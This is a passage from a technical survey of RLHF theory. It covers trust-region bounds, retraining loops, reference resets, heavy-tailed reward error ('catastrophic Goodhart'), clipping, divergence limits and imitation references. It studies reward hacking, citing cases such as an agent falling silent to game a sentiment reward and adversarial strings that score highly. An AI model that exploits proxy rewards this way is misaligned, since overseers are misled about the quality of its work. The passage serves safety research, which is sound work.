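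$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\,\bar A_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

For small α, the benefit grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so if $\mathbb A$ is positive, a small enough step always improves the policy, even if $\pi'$ chooses badly in some states. But the recommended steps are tiny. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and $\mathbb A=0.1$, α is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

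### The trust region bound

Nobody wants to store a growing mixture of neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), extended the guarantee to any policy that chooses its actions at random. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward and $\rho_{\text{old}}(s)$ the discounted number of visits that the old policy makes to state $s$. Their estimate of the new policy's reward is

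$$\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\sum_s\rho_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

This uses the new policy's actions but the old policy's states, because the developer only has data from the old policy. The bound limits the resulting error:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

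where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

One of the two proofs of the bound runs the old and new policies side by side. If their action distributions differ by at most α in total variation in every state, their random choices can be linked so that they choose the same action at least a fraction 1 − α of the time. The estimate is wrong only if the policies have already reached different states and the new policy also acts differently from the old one in its current state. The probability of each shrinks in proportion to α, so the error shrinks with α². The squared total variation is never larger than the KL divergence, which gives the bound in terms of KL divergence.

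If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side equals $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. The policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore cannot have a lower reward than the old policy. Repeating the procedure never lowers the reward, provided that the advantages are exact.

At each step the algorithm collects new data from the current policy, re-estimates that policy's advantages and state visits, and measures the next policy's distance from it. It does not re-estimate the reward function. $J$ is the expected value of whatever reward the algorithm receives, so if that reward is a proxy, the bound guarantees only that the expected proxy reward never falls.

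The bound is too strict for practical use, even as a guarantee about the proxy. With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most one, $C$ is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.001 nats subtracts about 40 points of discounted reward from the guarantee. Schulman and colleagues note that following the bound would make the steps very small. They instead limit the average KL divergence over states to some δ, and report that training still tends to improve the policy steadily. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) show that the average limit also has a guarantee, though a weaker one. A step can lower the reward, but the maximum loss is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, so dividing δ by four only halves it.

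*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the bound to language models, using the largest KL divergence over prompts, and adds that the guarantee also holds with the two policies swapped inside the KL divergence. If a whole response counts as one action and ends the episode, there are no later rewards to discount, so γ is effectively zero and so is $C$. The estimate is then already exact, apart from sampling error, because the prompts do not depend on the policy. Small steps still limit sampling error in that setting, but they need a justification other than the TRPO bound. If the actions are tokens, or turns in a long conversation, the correction matters again.

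### Retraining on the data a model creates

A developer who also wants to re-estimate the reward faces a feedback loop. A new reward model changes the policy, and the policy changes the responses from which the next reward model learns. *Performative Prediction* studies when such a loop settles down. Recall that $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues analyze repeated risk minimization, in which each model is the best one for the data that its predecessor produced:

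$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The map from parameters θ to the data distribution $D(\theta)$ is ε-sensitive if $W(D(\theta),D(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$ for all pairs of parameters, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the loss is $m$-strongly convex in θ, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as a parabola with second derivative $m$. Suppose also that its gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of change in the data or the parameters. If ε is below $m/M$, repeated retraining converges to a single point.

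Changing the deployed parameters by a distance $d$ moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$, which changes the average gradient by at most $M\varepsilon d$. By strong convexity, the minimizer then moves by at most $(M\varepsilon/m)\,d$. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between two candidate models by at most $\varepsilon M/m$, and the process converges if that factor is below one.

The point of convergence is stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the data it creates, but it need not be optimal. In the coin example from earlier, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, retraining on the data that θ creates gives 0.2 + 0.1θ. Starting from 0.2, the parameters are 0.22, 0.222 and so on, converging to about 0.2222. The parameter with the lowest performative risk is 0.25. Retraining never reaches it because each round fits the current data without accounting for how a different parameter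 would change that data.

In this example, the difference between the stable and optimal points hardly affects the risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a general bound of $2L_z\varepsilon/m$ on the distance between them, where $L_z$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that stability can imply a low risk when the loss is strongly convex and the sensitivity is reasonably small.

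*Outside the Echo Chamber* also proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large, and that the only stable point can be the worst possible choice. In an example with one parameter θ between −1 and 1, deploying θ makes every data point $z$ equal to $0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2-z\theta$. Here $m$ and $M$ are both 1, so the condition for convergence holds. Each round of retraining multiplies the parameter by 0.75, so it converges to zero. But the performative risk is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero. A developer who started at θ = 1, one of the two best choices, would move closer to the worst one with each round of retraining.

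If the condition fails, there may be no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. This happens, for instance, if the outcome is always 1 when the model predicts less than one half and always 0 otherwise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) traces such failures to discontinuous distribution maps. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that without strong convexity, joint smoothness or low sensitivity, repeated risk minimization has no convergence guarantee.

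The theorem does not apply directly to RLHF, because a neural reward model does not have a strongly convex loss, but the sensitivity has a counterpart there. If retraining changes every score by at most Δ, the optimized policy, which is an exponential tilt, moves by at most $\Delta/(2\beta)$ in total variation. Halving β doubles that bound, so a developer who optimizes harder between rounds should expect a less stable loop.

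The difference between stability and optimality also applies here. Suppose the reward model scores Good at −1 and scores the reference policy's other responses correctly. At β = 0.25 the policy gives Good about once in 500 attempts, so 100 new labels have an 18% chance of including it. The reward model is accurate on nearly everything the policy now produces, so retraining is unlikely to change it much. Re-estimation corrects overrated responses much more readily than underrated ones because the policy gives overrated responses more often and underrated ones less often.

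*Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) describes a political party that keeps adjusting its platform to the latest polls, while voters' opinions shift in response to the platform. The party does worse than it could because it ignores its own influence. The paper's algorithm adds a term for how the distribution will change in response to the decision, which requires some knowledge of that change. In RLHF the developer already has that knowledge, and lacks only people's judgments of the new responses.

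### Ambiguity sets that move with the decision

Repeated retraining uses the latest data as if they were exact. Several papers since 2024 put a ball around them instead, so the ambiguity set moves with the decision:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P(\theta)}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from a developer's best guess at the distribution map and build an uncertainty set of every map within ρ nats of that guess at every θ. If the true map is in the set, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true performative risk, by the same argument as for a fixed ball. To leading order, the robust model's excess risk is at most $\sqrt{\rho V}$, where $V$ is the variance of the loss at the true optimum. Their bound for the ordinary solution instead depends on the largest error in the guessed map at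 any θ, including parameters nobody would deploy.

The assumption that the set contains the true map does most of the work here, and Xue and Sun do not derive it from data. Qu, Jia and You (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing*, do. They have records of past decisions and outcomes, interpolate between them to get a reference distribution for every possible decision, and draw a Wasserstein ball around each. With a chosen probability, all the balls contain their true distributions at once if the radius is

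$$r=(c_1+c_2)\,g+\text{(sampling error at the decisions tried)}.$$

Here $g$ is the largest distance from any allowed decision to the nearest recorded decision, $c_1$ depends on the interpolation, and $c_2$ bounds how fast the true distribution changes with the decision. The theorem assumes that decisions and outcomes come from bounded sets and that a finite $c_2$ exists, and using the formula requires a value for $c_2$.

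Suppose a charging station can set any price from 0 to 10 and has tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so $g$ is 1. Halving $g$ would take about twice as many prices. With ten separate decisions, it would take about 1,000 times as many combinations. More customers at the prices already tried would not reduce this part of the radius. If the decision were the parameters of a reward model, no feasible number of training runs would cover the possibilities.

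Other work seeks a stable point instead of the optimum. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, hold the ambiguity set fixed at the previous decision while solving for the next, which replaces a hard problem with a sequence of tractable ones. Under the same conditions as ordinary retraining, the process converges to a decision that is optimal for the ambiguity set it induces. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, draw a new Wasserstein ball around the data from each deployed model and let the radius vary with the model. They prove convergence under similar conditions, plus one that keeps the adversary's problem easy to solve. The user chooses the radius, and convergence does not depend on whether the ball contains the true distribution.

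These methods would add little for an RLHF developer, because limiting each update already keeps the next policy in a KL ball around the current one, without any assumption about Lipschitz constants. All four papers also assume the loss is known, whereas in RLHF the true reward is the uncertain part. Moving the center of the ball to a new policy reduces that uncertainty only if someone labels the new policy's responses.

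### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Small steps have another purpose, which has nothing to do with errors in the reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study whether training can find the best responses that a language model already gives occasionally. They define a policy's response coverage as

$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

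where $\mathcal Y^*_x$ is the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt $x$. This is the average number of attempts needed to get one of them, so a lower number is better.

REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm on which PPO builds, can make coverage much worse while the average reward rises. Suppose a model gives the best response, with reward 1, 17% of the time, and a nearly equal one, with reward 0.9, 60% of the time. The remaining 23% is spread over many rare responses with reward zero. A gradient step changes each response's logit, the score that determines its probability, in proportion to its probability times its reward minus the average reward of 0.71. That product is 0.114 for the common response and 0.049 for the best one, so the common response's logit rises faster. If training follows the gradient in small steps, the average reward climbs from 0.71 to about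 0.90 while the best response's probability falls from 17% to about 2%. It recovers later, but slowly, because its gradient shrinks along with its probability.

Huang and colleagues prove that the fall can be far more severe. In their construction, the initial policy needs at most six attempts on average to give an optimal response. REINFORCE then takes a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt\tau$ to get within τ of the highest reward, even with exact gradients. Kakade and Langford described a similar plateau in 2002 in a two-state environment, where learning in one state cut the agent's time in the other from 20% to about one ten-millionth.

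A KL penalty with a fixed reference does not prevent this collapse. The penalty has to be weak, with β on the order of τ, for the policy to get within τ of the best reward. A penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after coverage has collapsed.

The remedy is a reference reset, which replaces the reference policy with the most recent policy during training. Huang and colleagues call the general scheme Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. In each round, training approximately solves

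$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

and makes the solution the next reference. The penalty can be strong because each round only has to make a modest improvement. If every round reaches its exact solution, the tilts multiply, and after $t$ rounds

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The gap to the highest reward is then at most $\beta\log\mathcal C_{\text{ref}}/t$, and the probability of an optimal response never falls.

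Inexact rounds also work if their errors are small enough. With an initial coverage of 6 and β = 1, getting within 0.01 of the highest reward takes 249 rounds, and on at least 80% of prompts every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the initial one does. But the theorem requires each round to end within about $6\times10^{-9}$ nats of its exact solution. Huang and colleagues observe that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per round and often leave out the penalty. Their full guarantees assume a simplified policy with fixed features and a reward that is linear in those features. The comparison they plot uses exact gradients on a small constructed problem, not a language model. The theory gives a plausible reason why resets, which DeepSeek's training procedure also uses, help optimization, but it does not establish how much they help in practice.

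### Small steps and total drift

Huang and colleagues define an optimal response by the reward used in training. If that reward is a flawed proxy, their theorem implies that resets preserve access to the responses the proxy overrates and let training converge on them. They do not discuss this case, but it follows from their formula. Since the tilts multiply, $t$ exact rounds with penalty β give the same policy as a single run with penalty $\beta/t$ and a fixed reference, so enough resets have the same effect as a very weak penalty.

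The table shows the results of exact resets with β = 1 in the four-response example, where a fixed reference would keep the true reward at 0.23 indefinitely. The KL columns are for the run that optimizes the proxy reward. The last column gives the reward reached when the same procedure optimizes the true reward instead.

| Round | KL from previous policy | KL from original reference | True reward, training on frozen proxy | True reward, training on true reward |
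|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.27 | −0.11 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 6.47 | −1.92 | 0.86 |

Each of the four rounds moves the policy by at most 0.6 nats, and the four divergences sum to 1.2, but the final policy is 6.5 nats from the initial one. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Total variation does, but the bound it gives becomes useless over many updates. If each update stays within 0.01 nats, the bound on total variation reaches its maximum of 1 after 15 updates and no longer rules anything out. A cap on probability ratios also compounds. If each update can multiply a response's probability by at most 1.1, a response with probability 0.0001 can still reach probability 1 in 97 updates.

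TRPO's trust region limits how far each update moves the policy, and the usual KL penalty in RLHF limits the total movement because its reference is fixed, so neither can replace the other. Resetting the reference removes the limit on total movement, leaving only the number of rounds to restrain the policy. In the example, stopping after round two would be best, but the developer cannot tell this from the proxy reward, which rises in every round.

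Re-estimating the reward changes the outcome. Suppose the developer labels 100 responses after round two, finds an Exploit and corrects its score to −3. Two more rounds then bring the true reward to 0.69 and 0.86, the same to two decimals as if the reward had been right from the start. Moving the center gives the policy freedom to improve, but the reward must also be updated to check where the policy is going. Experiments that retrain reward models during training test whether new labels arrive soon enough, but the labels also have to be right. If annotators rate an Exploit as highly as the reward model does, retraining preserves the error, and each reset takes the policy further toward the Exploit.

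## The case that no distance bound is enough

Distance bounds assume that a policy close to its reference behaves much like it, but critics point to cases where this fails. A policy can gain a lot of proxy reward by putting a tiny probability on responses with enormous scores. A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on average and still favor the worst response. The reference may also be a learned model that allows behavior the people it imitates would never show.

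### High scores at almost no distance

The KL penalty's lower bound on the true reward comes from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, and it disappears if large overestimates are too common. Losing the bound does not by itself show that the policy will do badly, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ax}$ for every positive $a$. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target $M$ and any positive $ε$, some policy has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference below $ε$.

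To construct one, let $p$ be the reference probability of a score above $t$. Raise that probability to δ and scale down all other responses in proportion. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\delta\log\frac{\delta}{p}+(1-\delta)\log\frac{1-\delta}{1-p}\;\le\;\delta\log\frac{\delta}{p}.$$

Suppose a policy raises the probability of scores above $t$ from $p$ to $\delta$ and otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities. If scores average zero under the reference, the average rises by more than $(\delta-p)\,t$. If $\delta=c/t$ and $t$ grows, this gain is at least $c$ in the limit, because $pt$ goes to zero for any distribution with a finite mean. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $(c/t)\log(1/p)$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero, whereas with an exponential tail, $\log(1/p)$ equals $t$ and the divergence stays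 near $c$.

Suppose a response scores above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for every $x\ge1$, which is a Pareto distribution with a mean of 1.5. Every policy in this table has an average proxy reward 10 points above the reference.

| Responses made more common | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 6.7% | 0.68 | 4,500 |
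| Scores above 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.67% | 0.098 | 45,000 |
| Scores above 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.067% | 0.013 | 440,000 |
| Scores above 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.0067% | 0.0016 | 4,400,000 |

The true reward hardly changes. If it is normally distributed under the reference, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality limits the change in its mean to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations, which is 0.16 in the third row. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that optimization achieves nothing, not that it does great harm. Great harm would require a true reward with a heavy lower tail. The same construction, applied to the true reward with its sign reversed, would then give policies with a tiny KL divergence and an arbitrarily low average true reward.

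The result also applies to language models, because a model that writes one token at a time can produce any distribution over finished texts at the same total KL divergence. But the theorem shows only that these policies exist. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the usual penalized objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the training dynamics. Kwa and colleagues think true reward may well rise in that case, and they consider a fixed cap on KL more dangerous. Under a cap, a policy must divide the allowed KL between better answers and more extreme exploits. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, the policy gains more proxy reward by giving up quality to make the exploits more extreme.

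### When the error is light-tailed and independent

Optimizing a proxy reward can still raise the true reward $u$ when the reward model's error δ is independent of it. The exponential tilt is the product of $e^{u/\beta}$ and $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Under independence, the second factor does not affect how $u$ is distributed, so the policy improves as if it had optimized the true reward with the same β. If $u$ and δ are both normal with a standard deviation of one, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, the true reward has risen by 2.8 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero if it has no upper bound and both it and the error have light tails.

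They find the same contrast when a developer keeps only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence. Suppose the true reward is standard normal. If the error is also standard normal, responses with a proxy score of at least 10 have an average true reward of about 5. If the error follows the Pareto distribution above, the average is about 0.3, and it falls to 0.03 at a threshold of 100. With Pareto error, a very high proxy score is almost always the sum of an extreme error and an ordinary true reward.

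Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions of it fail. In one counterexample, the true reward is standard normal and the error is zero, except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. There the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of true reward, and all tails are light. But large errors occur only in the middle band, so nearly every response with a very high proxy score comes from it. However high the threshold, the average true reward of the selected responses cannot grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because selection favors the top of the band, but their point stands.)

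### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous. A search for adversarial text found a string that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence from Llama of 13.4 nats.

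Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports scores from a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on competition mathematics problems. The full distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores fit a normal tail in all nine further examples checked. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

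These tests are weak evidence about the region that matters, because the responses in the second row of the table appear once in a billion attempts and no feasible sample would include them. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026), which studies toxicity scores rather than reward models, shows that estimates from smaller samples are also unreliable. Zhou estimates the tail index, which is zero for exponential-like tails and one third for the Pareto example. Adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. Scores between 0 and 1 also gave spurious indices of around 0.9 to 1.2, which fell to about zero or slightly below once Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale and raised the threshold. Kwa and colleagues used unbounded scores, so their test avoids that error, but Zhou notes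 that they did not check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds. Even a tail index of exactly zero would not show that the tail is light, because a lognormal distribution has an index of zero and is still heavy-tailed by the definition above.

Light tails may not be enough in any case. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses to each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, using six open reward models. Correct responses had the higher average score, but incorrect ones often had the larger variance. The highest of $n$ normal scores is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins. Writing $c$ for correct and $w$ for wrong responses, the best wrong score catches up at about

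$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If correct responses score one point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this happens at about 260 samples. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 it would take $e^{50}$ samples, so the flaw would never matter. The variance of the error depends on whether the response is correct, which violates independence as the counterexample does. Conversely, Yano and colleagues show that a heavy-tailed reward is harmless if correct responses dominate its tail. A developer therefore cannot tell from the shape of the overall tail whether optimization is safe.

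### Clipping the reward

Every finite set of responses has a highest score, so no real reward model is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The heavy-tail theorem's construction can still work if the scores get high enough, but a developer can prevent this by clipping them. If all scores lie within a range of width $B$, a policy at a KL divergence of $D$ can gain at most $B\sqrt{D/2}$ in average proxy reward, so a tiny divergence allows only a tiny gain.

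But clipping does not make the proxy accurate. The rewards in the four-response example are bounded, and optimization still produces a bad policy. If the developer clips the proxy at 1, Good and Exploit get the same score and keep their original probability ratio of 1,000 to 1, so the true reward rises toward 0.996 as β shrinks. If the developer clips it at 2, Exploit still scores higher than Good, and the policy converges on Exploit. The right clipping level depends on the highest proxy score good responses get and the lowest score exploits get.

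Clipping also fails when the true reward has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its reward were clipped. Bounded scores can also cluster near the maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models the probability that a score lies within $u$ of its maximum as $u^{1/\kappa}$ and estimates $\kappa$ separately for each prompt. If $\kappa$ is 1, 1% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum, but if $\kappa$ is 4, 32% do, and small errors determine which of them scores highest.

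### Stricter distances

The last column of the Pareto table suggests another reply, which is to bound the chi-squared divergence. As the KL divergence falls toward zero, chi-squared rises into the millions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's gain in proxy reward is at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the score under the reference. Here $s$ is 0.87, so any policy that gains 10 points has a chi-squared divergence of at least 133.

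This fails when the variance is infinite. If the probability of a score above $x$ were $x^{-1.5}$, moving a probability of $c/t$ to scores above $t$ would cost a chi-squared divergence of about $c^2/\sqrt t$, which goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, a family that includes both measures:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w^\alpha\big],\qquad w=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

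The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α goes to 1, equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. By Hölder's inequality, a limit on this divergence bounds the gain whenever the reward has a finite moment of order $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. This requires a finite variance at order 2, but only a finite mean when the ratio itself is capped. Quantilizers obey such a cap, so their gain stays bounded for heavier-tailed rewards than the other limits can handle.

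Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$, up to a constant factor, for some positive $\theta$ and $K$. Their bound has additive constants that remain when the divergence is zero, so it does not show that a small divergence keeps the gain small.

They also tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for the true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept the sign, so at a power of 8 a score of 3 becomes 6,561. With a KL penalty, the larger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and leveled off. A second experiment, using an attack that searches for meaningless strings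 of tokens with high scores, showed the same pattern. Both experiments compared the penalties at the same strength, β = 1. Because the Rényi divergence of a given policy never decreases as the order rises, and KL is the divergence of order 1, the Rényi penalties were at least as heavy as the KL penalty for every policy. Some of their advantage may come from that.

None of these limits makes optimization useful. When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a best-of-$N$ sampler does limited harm because it cannot make any response more than $N$ times as likely as it is under the base policy. But if $N$ is large, the sampler picks responses mainly for their errors and gains almost no true reward, a problem that only a better reward model can fix.

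### Low average error and high regret

A reward model with small, bounded errors can also lead to a very bad policy. Let true rewards run from 0 to 1, and suppose the reference gives the worst response with probability $p$. A reward model that scores this response 1.01 and everything else correctly has an average error of about $p$. The policy that maximizes its scores always gives the worst response, so its regret is the maximum possible. A test of average error can rule this out only if it can detect an error smaller than the probability of the rarest bad response. A particular 100-token text whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, which is too small for any achievable test to detect.

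A KL penalty alone doesn't keep reward errors that are small on average from having a large effect on the optimized policy. With β = 1 and every other response scoring about zero, a response with probability one in a million under the reference policy gets about half of the optimized policy's probability if it scores 14. If that score is entirely error, it adds only 0.000014 to the average error under the reference policy. As a response's reference probability $p$ shrinks, the score required grows as $\beta\log(1/p)$, but its contribution to the average error, $p\,\beta\log(1/p)$, goes to zero.

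Clipping and a KL penalty work better together than either does alone, because together they cap the probability ratio. If scores lie within a range $B$, the exponential tilt can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{B/\beta}$. With $B=10$ and $\beta=1$ this factor is about 22,000, so the one-in-a-million response can reach at most 2.2%. With $\beta=2$ the factor is 148. The cap is useful when $B/\beta$ is small. In the four-response example, the three available scores span 3 points, and at $\beta=1/3$ the cap is $e^9$, or about 8,100, which is too loose to help.

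A chi-squared limit gives a more general bound. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward model under the reference, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|\delta|\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

For the policy at β = 1/3, ε is 0.06 and chi-squared is 477, so the bound is 1.31. The actual average error is also 1.31, compared with 0.0006 under the reference. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that a chi-squared penalty of weight β can cancel the growing chi-squared term and leave an overoptimization error on the order of $\varepsilon^2/\beta$. The method rejects good policies if the weight is too large, and overoptimization returns if it is too small. The penalty answers the objection if the developer knows ε, but the developer will underestimate ε from a sample that contains no exploit, and will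 also overestimate the correlation that ORPO relies on.

### A reference that is only an imitation

The replies so far all assume the reference is reliable. For a language model, the reference is a network that predicts what people would write, and its mistakes can make a distance limit meaningless. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple case in which people never take some action and their imitator takes it once in 200 attempts. The people's behavior diverges from the imitator's by only 0.005 nats, which counts as excellent imitation. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

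Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It gives every computable model of human behavior a prior weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, where length is the number of bits in the shortest program for the model, so simpler models start with more weight. It then updates these weights on a record of human actions and predicts by taking the weighted average of the models' predictions.

Suppose an event $E$ has never happened. For each model in the imitator's average, another model makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then follows a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Its program needs only Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward function, a number used in the search for the plan, and some fixed code, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original. The two models agree until $E$ happens, so earlier data cannot reduce this ratio.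 When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives the plan a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$, and a policy that always follows the plan is at most about Δ bits from the imitator. If Δ is 20, that is at most about 14 nats over the agent's whole lifetime.

More human data helps only by making $E$ harder to describe, since simple events tend to have happened already. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

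No real language model is an ideal Bayesian, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether the mechanism appears in practice. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The open model Mixtral served as both the student and the reference policy. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence per 256-token conversation.

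The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Once a conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so most of the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral came at the start and staying silent added very little. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same limit on total KL divergence, so a low divergence per token does not ensure good behavior. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it judged Mixtral's own better than those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

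A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something the reference would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent like this even once in 22,000 conversations, although they did not check the training data. The results show that a policy can lock onto a simple pattern while staying close to the reference. They do not confirm the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing plans are simple to describe, and the harm was mild.

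Changing the distance helps only if the limit is also tight. The policy in the theorem makes nothing more than about $2^\Delta$ times as likely, so its Rényi divergence of every order is also at most about Δ bits, and a Rényi limit of 14 nats would allow the plan, as a KL limit does. Suppose instead that the limit is 2.3 nats and the imitator gives the plan a probability of $2^{-20}$. A KL limit of that size lets the policy follow the plan in about 20% of its lifetimes. A cap of 10 on the probability ratio, which is also 2.3 nats, lets it do so in about one in 100,000. The cap must cover whole lifetimes, because per-token caps compound. Total variation is worse than either. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy optimized under a total variation limit raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if its reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

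They propose a better reference, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. If the plausible models put the probability of Exploit between zero and 0.0002, the imitator gives it zero. The imitator's probabilities then sum to less than one, and it asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the human is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the human.

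This avoids the problem the theorem identifies, and the probability that the imitator asks for help tends to zero over time. But nobody can yet compute a pessimistic imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate one, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every plausible model of the human.

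## Whether any ball can contain the outputs an optimizer finds

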